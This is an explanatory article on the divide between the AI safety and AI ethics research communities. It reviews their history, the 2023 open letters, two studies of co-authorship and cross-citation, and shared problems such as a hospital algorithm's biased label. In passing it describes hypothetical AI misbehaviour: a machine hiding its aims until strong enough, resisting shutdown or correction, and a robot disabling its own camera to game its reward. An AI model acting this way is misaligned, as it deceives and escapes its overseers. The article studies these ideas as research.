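# How AI safety researchers weigh working with the bias and fairness community

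## The two communities and the origin of their dispute

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. The safety community works mainly on keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe. The ethics community, also called the bias and fairness community, works mainly on discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms of systems already in use, above all harms to people with little power. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, called the difference mostly one of emphasis. Safety research centres on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, while ethics research covers biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use.

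The two communities both want governments to regulate AI, and both believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas observed in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). But they get on badly. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that he had until recently thought their names meant almost the same thing, and had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who researches AI safety, thought the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

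### AI safety

The oldest arguments in AI safety come from philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to Current Affairs (2020). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is still the standard statement of these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described decision theorist, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Häggström's summary of the AI safety researchers' argument starts from two premises. The first is that engineers can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to gain power, and may do so fairly soon. The second is that, unless its makers take great care, the machine may end up with goals unlike theirs and put those goals ahead of human welfare. Two theses support the second premise. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a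 brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently intelligent machine will try to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goals intact, because these help with nearly any final goal. Bostrom added that such a machine might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström grants that nobody has proved any of this the way one proves a theorem.

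A more practical strand grew up inside machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence at all. They imagined an office cleaning robot and asked how it might go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
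- It throws out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers, because its owners cannot check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues also wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy and expected it to overlap fruitfully with their own, and nothing in the paper suggests a rivalry.

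Much of the field's money and many of its recruits have come through effective altruism, a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists also hold some form of longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. This view leads easily to concern about AI, because if people in the far future count as much as people alive today, and there could be enormous numbers of them, then preventing extinction outweighs almost anything else a donor could pay for. In a critical article for Semafor, *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), Louise Matsakis named Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the wealthy backers of safety work. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Some of the institute's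 grant money reached Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Most of his co-authors worked at Google or OpenAI, so those companies were also funding safety work.

Safety researchers have to rely on unusual kinds of evidence, because the systems that worry them most are more capable than any they can test. They reason from premises, forecast from trends and experiment on present models as stand-ins for later ones. Critics in AI ethics object that people then assign probabilities to catastrophe without any basis.

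### AI ethics

AI ethics drew on studies of algorithmic bias, on critical theory, and on science and technology studies, the social science of how technology and society shape each other. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), have run since 2018.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper from the first FAccT conference, became a model for the field. It tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets could not reveal much about race because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The programs'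 highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

The audit measured a fault in a product on sale, which is evidence that safety researchers can seldom offer. But it measured only errors, so linking them to harm took a further argument. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that American police already ran face recognition searches, where a wrong match made with high confidence can put an innocent person under suspicion. Ethics researchers also give weight to testimony from the people affected, such as gig workers and the moderators who filter a model's output.

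Timnit Gebru moved from Microsoft to Google, where she came to co-lead the ethical AI team and worked on the paper that made the field famous. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, which learn to predict text from vast amounts of it, had grown too big. They pointed to the energy used in training, and argued that climate change would fall hardest on the communities least likely to benefit from the models. They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that nobody can properly document a collection so large. They also held that these models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, while readers supply the meaning. This last point matters for the dispute that followed, because anyone who believes it will find talk of such systems seizing power far-fetched.

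Google's managers rejected a draft of the paper in late 2020. Gebru set conditions for staying at the company, and on 2 December she announced on Twitter that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, had fired her. She linked the dismissal to an email in which she had accused Google of supporting diversity only in words. Fortune (2020) reported that Dean told staff Gebru had offered to resign and Google had accepted. Both sides agree that she set conditions and that Google refused them, but they disagree over whether this amounted to resigning. Gebru wrote that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back.

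Dean objected that the draft ignored recent work on efficiency and bias, and that its authors had left only one day for internal review. A reporter for MIT Technology Review obtained a copy and found 128 references (*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. In February 2021, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell (Kahn, 2021), who is listed among the paper's authors as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

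The episode exposed how much AI ethics research depended on company money. Four of the draft's six authors worked for Google. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who wrote it with Gebru and kept her job, said that many of the field's top experts worked at large technology firms because that was where the money was, and she feared a chilling effect. The same dependence led to a complaint about AI safety, recorded by Bristow and colleagues, that companies punished people for raising present harms and later invested in, or at least claimed to care about, the safety community's concerns.

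### The public break of 2023

The hostility was already public in June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* came out, when Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence was a distraction from sexism and racism in working systems. Few people outside the field noticed the quarrel until the spring of 2023, when three short texts appeared within about two months.

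The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 28 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They wanted labs to use the pause to work on shared, independently audited safety protocols. They also asked for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for safety research. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

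The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued nearly the opposite about what language models can do. They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objecting to nearly everything else in it. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. They said the letter had left out the exploitation of workers and theft of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they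 wanted the people most affected to have a say. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Their charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions about AI alone. But it did not mention discrimination, the people who label data, or the artists whose work was used to train the models, subjects on which Gebru and her colleagues had spent their careers.

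On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The heads of the biggest AI companies had not signed the pause letter, but this time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the lead author of *Concrete Problems* seven years earlier, all signed. Signing committed them to no particular action, which did little to reassure critics who suspected that talk of extinction suited the industry. The statement did not mention present harms. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did call it crucial to address the damage AI was already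 doing, but probably far fewer people read it than saw the headlines.

### Why the labels mislead

Bristow and colleagues warn against reading these exchanges as a fight between two opposing camps. In their description, the stereotypical ethicist cares about social harms, locates the cause in society and thinks recent excitement about AI is unjustified, while the stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and thinks the excitement is justified. Plenty of people fit neither description, and there are other camps, including the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

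The names for the two communities also cause harm. "Near-term" is inaccurate for bias and inequality, which will persist for a long time, and it can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" is flattering to the people it describes and probably wrong, since Bristow and colleagues expected that failures to control AI could cause serious harm within a decade. Longtermism and effective altruism are positions in moral philosophy, so "ethics" does not describe only one side. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system poses no safety problem for the people it picks out. Even "alignment", the technical term for making an AI system do what people want, can be a euphemism when the "misaligned" system has denied somebody a job.

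Some disagreement remains even when the terms are clear. According to Bristow and colleagues, a basic cause is that safety researchers generally think uncontrollable AI will become possible if development continues, while ethicists think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers are more likely to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethicists are more likely to prioritize the worst-off.

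Some researchers nonetheless engage with both communities' concerns. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the pause letter while directing Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and in 2019 he had written with Stephen Cave about how to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* in 2023 that taking doomsday risks seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, also signed the pause letter.

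Safety researchers who want to work with the bias and fairness community are attracted by its methods for auditing real systems and its allies in campaigns for regulation. Approaching that community carries an empathetic cost, which is the effort, exposure to hostility and risk of seeming false or condescending that come with trying to understand and befriend one's critics. Bristow and colleagues experienced some of this when they wrote a paper in favour of bridge-building. They judged the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and thanked their reviewers without naming them. There is also a political cost, which is the support a community loses with one party, government or public when people link it to the other side's cause. Safety researchers have to decide whether shared research and lobbying justify these drawbacks, and on what terms.

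## How rarely the two communities work together

The public break of 2023 is a poor guide to how most researchers behave, because open letters and Twitter threads come from people with strong opinions. Two pairs of researchers studied ordinary academic papers instead. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts who writes with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how papers from each community treat the other. Both report little contact, but the amount depends a good deal on how one counts, and some of their most quotable figures mean less than they appear to.

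### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University did their study without outside funding and released it in December 2025. They then presented it at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body that tries to bring the two communities together. The proceedings came out in July 2026.

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT and AIES, which cover AI ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. To find the relevant papers, they wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, including "reward hacking", "sandbagging" and "existential risk", and a list of 102 ethics keywords, including "disparate impact",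 "predictive policing" and "labor rights".

Searching by keyword let in too many irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers whose type they already knew. The safety list caught 91% of the safety papers and the ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. So they added a second filter, using a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to classify whether each remaining paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, based on its title and abstract. Two people checked 120 of the classifications. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113. After both filters, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained.

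Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched across the two lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They called a paper "pure" safety if it scored 1, "pure" ethics if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it fell in between. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers, or 9.5% of the total. They scored authors the same way, pooling all of an author's papers.

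The word lists are rough. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" count as safety keywords, so a FAccT paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could earn a safety point. The language model's instructions also gave a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, though many people work on this without any interest in extinction. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things researchers mean by an "aligned" system: it does its task reliably, it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or it does not try to take over. Keywords cannot reliably separate these meanings, so the "safety" half of Roytburg and Miller's data is much broader than the community that worries about catastrophe.

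Next, Roytburg and Miller drew a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group.

A toy network with six links shows how homophily is calculated. Ana, Ben and Caro are safety researchers, and each has written with the other two, which makes three links. Dev, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Dev has written with Eli, and Eli with Fay, which makes two more. The sixth link is a paper that Caro wrote with Dev. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83.3%. For each group separately, it is 75% for safety researchers (three of their four links) and 66.7% for ethics researchers (two of their three).

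Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within a group, with 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If people in two large groups of about equal size picked co-authors at random, roughly half of the links would stay within a group. Roytburg and Miller also kept every link in place and shuffled the group labels at random many times. Homophily, the tendency to link within one's own group, was almost never as high in the shuffled networks as in the real one. Researchers therefore strongly prefer to work with their own side.

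But it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to sides. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right by their own definitions. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the paper would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore include someone with a mixed record. The three percentages are also consistent with each other only if each author counted belongs to one of two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. Presumably they sorted at least some of the mixed authors by which way they leaned, but they don't give a cut-off.

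Among people with two or more papers, 51% are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. Some of the mixed group are probably there only because the word "validation" happened to appear in an abstract. Even so, about half of these regular authors have used both vocabularies, so the two communities don't seem to be completely separate. The 83.1% is better read as a tendency to write with people who lean toward the same field.

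Roytburg and Miller's second network, which links papers that share an author, supports the same conclusion. Homophily falls to 71.2%, and for safety papers it is only 46.5%, so when a safety paper shares an author with another pure paper, the other paper is slightly more likely to be about ethics than about safety. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who write on both subjects and so connect whole clusters of papers, though the number may not be so small, given how many authors are mixed.

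### How far apart they are

Homophily measures only direct collaboration. Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between authors, where each step is a shared paper. In the toy network, Ana reaches Dev in two steps, through Caro. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other. (The share of links that cross the divide is also 16.9%, by coincidence.) Shuffling the labels raised the figure to 21.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

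That comparison makes the two communities sound cut off from each other. The figures for pairs within each community complicate the picture:

| Steps allowed | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another random ethics researcher. This is also true within seven steps, where the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant. Three steps is the only distance at which cross-group pairs are the least likely to be connected.

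A likely reason is that ethics researchers work in smaller and more scattered teams. The data contain about 3.4 pure safety authors for every pure safety paper, against about 2.5 for ethics, and bigger teams create more links. The 21.5% benchmark is also a little high compared with the average for pairs within a group (19.3%). Shuffling probably moved some of the labels onto mixed authors, who tend to have published more and to know more people. So part of the 4.6-point shortfall arises because ethics researchers are hard for anyone to reach, including one another.

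### Whether a few people hold the two together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities would break down without a handful of people. To test this, they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many ran through the researchers with the most co-authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1%.

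Nearly all of this concentration comes from the structure of the co-author network as a whole. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels leaves everybody's co-authors unchanged but removes any special role that particular people play between the two communities. With the labels shuffled, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, and the top 1% on 52.9%. The real figures are higher by 1.7 and 5.1 points, a small but statistically detectable difference. A few people with very many co-authors lie on most of the routes between any two groups in AI research, even groups chosen arbitrarily.

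Another comparison by Roytburg and Miller gives a larger difference. When they rewired the links at random, keeping each author's number of co-authors the same, the share of chains through the top 5% fell to 77.0%. But rewiring breaks up every research group and long partnership in the network, not just the ones that matter for the divide. The drop shows that AI researchers work in clusters, which was already known.

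The most dramatic result is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of chains running through the top 1% dropped to zero, which they took as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, all of whom were among the 100 removed. The share also drops to zero in both randomized networks.

One result does support their case. As they removed more of the best-connected authors, up to 400, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. The people with the most co-authors must therefore write across the divide more often than others do. This gives a safety researcher who wants an introduction to somebody in AI ethics some reason to ask a colleague with many co-authors.

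In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller mistakenly attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. The table behind that figure ranks authors, not papers. They left the wording unchanged in the published proceedings.

Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations because people cite for many reasons, including to disagree, whereas writing a paper together requires real involvement. They acknowledge that this leaves out influence. If a safety researcher changed how she tests her models after reading *Gender Shades* but never met either of its authors, the network would not show that influence.

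### What the papers contain about the other side

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring that kind of influence. They first published their study in March 2026 and revised it so heavily by October that only the later figures are worth using. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each community. Many of the ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES. They added safety papers from a list of organizations and individual researchers. They mapped the problems that the two communities share and asked how each paper handles the divide between them.

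They gave every paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper discusses the other community's positions, or the tension between the two:

- 1: the paper never addresses the other community as a field;
- 2: it names or cites the other community in passing;
- 3: the discussion is a major thread of the paper;
- 4: the discussion is the paper's central topic.

*Integration* measures how far a paper brings the two sets of concerns together:

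- 1: the paper stays within one community's way of seeing things, or treats the other only as an opponent;
- 2: topics from both appear, but only as technical ingredients, or the paper acknowledges the other side's concerns and keeps them separate;
- 3: the paper argues that the two sets of concerns are connected;
- 4: it builds a joint definition, method or proposal that serves both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and lower scores as low, which gives four combinations that they call modes of engagement. *Radical confrontation* is high on engagement and low on integration, meaning the paper engages with the other community to reject its view of the problem. *Disengagement* is low on both. *Compartmentalized coexistence* is low on engagement and high on integration, meaning the paper covers both communities' concerns but doesn't address the dispute between them.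 The name is slightly misleading, since a paper must connect the two sets of concerns to count. *Critical bridging* is high on both, and means working together on shared problems while openly stating the remaining disagreements.

They left 19 papers out of this analysis because they had no full text for them. The other 3,536 divided as follows:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
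|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, while safety papers were about twice as likely to fall into either of the two modes that combine both sets of concerns. This fits a complaint safety researchers make, that they reach out and get attacked for it. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers were confrontational, and nearly as many ethics papers (21) tried to connect the two communities.

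Indifference is far more common than hostility. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, about fifty for each one that confronts it. A safety researcher who knows AI ethics mainly from Twitter would find less hostility in its conference papers than they expected. Safety papers mention AI ethics more often, but 60% never do. Papers that do mention the other community usually do so only in passing. Papers with a mention that still count as disengaged make up 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers.

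### How far to trust the 95.4%

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They used the 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement, which is moderate on the usual scale, and 0.38 for integration, which is only fair.

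Then, wherever they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rarer modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the higher figures as the result of "independent human verification", but scores revised after reading the model's reasons are not independent of the model. Some of the changes surely corrected real oversights, since it is easy to miss a paragraph in a long paper. Still, the lower pair of figures is the better guide to whether another reader would sort these papers in the same way. Those figures are a reason to be careful with the finer comparisons, such as 1.19% against 2.14% for critical bridging, where reclassifying a dozen papers would change the result.

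The headline figure is more reliable. The check covered only 100 of the papers that the model classified as disengaged, and even if all 100 classifications had been correct, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of around 3%. At that rate, about a hundred engaged papers would have been misclassified as disengaged, and the three rarer modes would grow from under 5% of the total to about 7.5%, but the great majority of papers would still ignore the other community.

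The 95.4% figure is harder to interpret, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparable figure for any other pair of fields. Their scoring rules are strict about what counts as engagement. A paper by a fairness researcher who studies how models learn from human feedback, or by a safety researcher who also tests for privacy leaks, scores 1 unless it discusses the other community's positions. Most scientific papers solve a problem and never discuss their field's relationship with neighbouring fields. If 95% of papers on computer vision also ignore speech recognition, the finding is less remarkable than it looks. Roytburg and Miller's study is stronger here because they shuffled the labels to get a baseline.

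The choice of papers probably pushes the figure up as well. The safety collection includes work from the whole of Google Research, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of it has little to do with safety. *Consistency Models*, for example, is about generating images faster. Papers like this are unlikely to discuss AI ethics or attack it, so they lower the rates of both bridging and confrontation on the safety side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, because they thought it unclear what the term meant in practice. They call it a natural candidate for bridging, so leaving it out may have removed some of the most cooperative papers.

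The two literatures appear to be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared numerical summaries of the papers' wording year by year and found that the similarity had risen, mostly because safety papers were moving towards ethics papers. They add that this could be because researchers on both sides now use the same AI tools to polish their prose.

### Forums, social media and money

Both studies rely on formal papers, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many safety researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a web forum popular with the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. One reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Safety researchers outside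 universities gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, other reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

Habits like these bias the co-authorship figures. Roytburg and Miller took 1,349 papers from the two ethics conferences but only 112 from SaTML, the closest to a safety conference on their list, and they excluded preprints. Their network therefore overrepresents safety researchers who go to mainstream conferences and meet people from outside their own community there. Those who post on the forums and work only with friends are mostly missing, and including them would probably make the gap look wider. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered papers from several independent safety organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research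 Institute, but they acknowledge that they too may have missed activity on the forums.

The forums can also be hard for outsiders to join. According to Transformer, people who want to join the Alignment Forum must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and doing such research for a living is not enough. An ethics researcher who wanted to debate safety researchers where they talk to each other would first have to spend a long time earning that trust.

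Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference takes place. Much of the hostility is also on Twitter. The statement that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors issued against the pause letter was probably the most widely read confrontation between the two communities, but neither study would have counted it because it was not a research paper. Nor would they have counted private cooperation, such as a friendly review of a draft or a joint meeting with a legislator's staff.

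Funding may also help explain why the two communities rarely work together. Government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most safety organizations depend on donors close to effective altruism. Perhaps the best known, according to Transformer, is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) The same circle of donors pays for many of the programmes that train new safety researchers, and in the San Francisco Bay Area funders, researchers and company staff often work in the same few buildings and date one another. People who share funders, offices and flats will naturally write papers together, which could produce a good deal of homophily without any hostility towards AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect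 that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may drive confrontation more than ideas do, but they left all three out of their analysis. Both teams have made their data public, so someone could now match the papers' authors against grant records.

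## Technical problems that both communities work on

Few papers in either community discuss the other, but many papers in both study the same faults under different names. For example, developers sometimes give a system the wrong target because they cannot measure the right one. Safety researchers call this a misspecified objective. Fairness researchers, who do the technical part of AI ethics, often encounter it as a biased label, where the label is what an algorithm learns to predict.

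### When spending stood in for sickness

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest above the 55th percentile, the patient's own doctor decided.

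Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input.

The software was trained on the wrong label. The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons include trouble getting to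 appointments or fitting them around jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

Better prediction would not have helped, as a hypothetical case shows. Ruth and Dora have the same four chronic conditions. Ruth sees every specialist, and her care costs $10,000 a year, while Dora works two jobs and misses appointments, and her care costs $8,200. Software that predicts costs perfectly will always rank Ruth above Dora, so Ruth will get the place if only one is left.

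To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest:

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
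| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The differences in accuracy between the three labels were fairly small, so an engineer who compared them on accuracy alone could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from one label to another. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, information that no algorithm has in advance, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

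The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the original label, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, describes a tool called AEquity that can detect such label problems and help choose a fairer label, in this case using only 1,024 patient records.

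### The same failure as a safety problem

The hospital software goes wrong by the same steps as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* that switches off its own camera:

1. People want an outcome that is hard to measure, such as care for the sickest patients or a clean office.
2. They choose a stand-in that they can measure and that usually goes with the outcome, such as spending or a camera image without mess.
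3. The system becomes good at the stand-in.
4. In some cases the stand-in and the outcome come apart, and the system follows the stand-in.

When a measure diverges from what it is meant to track, a fairness researcher will want to know who is harmed. In the hospital it was mostly Black patients, which an average over all patients would have hidden. A safety researcher will want to know what happens as the system becomes more capable. The hospital software only ranked people, and the gap between spending and need existed before anyone installed it. The robot, however, creates a gap by its own actions, and a more capable robot would find more ways to do so.

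The repair was also easier than it would be in the cases that most worry safety researchers. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against diagnoses and blood tests, and the manufacturer was willing to change its product. Safety researchers have to plan for systems that may resist correction and whose work nobody can check so directly.

Still, the hospital provides some evidence about human oversight, which safety researchers often have to discuss in the abstract. Doctors could use their own judgement about the patients the software referred to them, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

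### Shared problems, different questions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped the overlap more broadly by sorting their collection of papers into types of risk and types of remedy. Six of the shared problems are especially relevant here:

| Problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations of automated decisions that are missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on | The mechanisms inside a model, as a way to understand, monitor and control it |
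| Weak benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests reveal poor performance, fragility, potential for misuse or uncontrollable abilities |
| Data shifts (a system meets data unlike its training data) | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it still works, including among other AI agents |
| Learning human values | Drawing out the values of different kinds of people and building them into systems | Inferring what people want from their behaviour or their ratings of a model's answers |
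| Misuse | Unethical commands, deepfake impersonation and, more recently, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) | A much larger body of work on jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other attacks |
| Governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |

The differences in emphasis lead to different research, and a good answer for one community could be useless to the other. If a bank's model refuses somebody a loan, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that the applicant can use, such as which debt to pay off before applying again. A safety researcher may want to find the part of the model that produced the refusal, to predict how the model will behave elsewhere.

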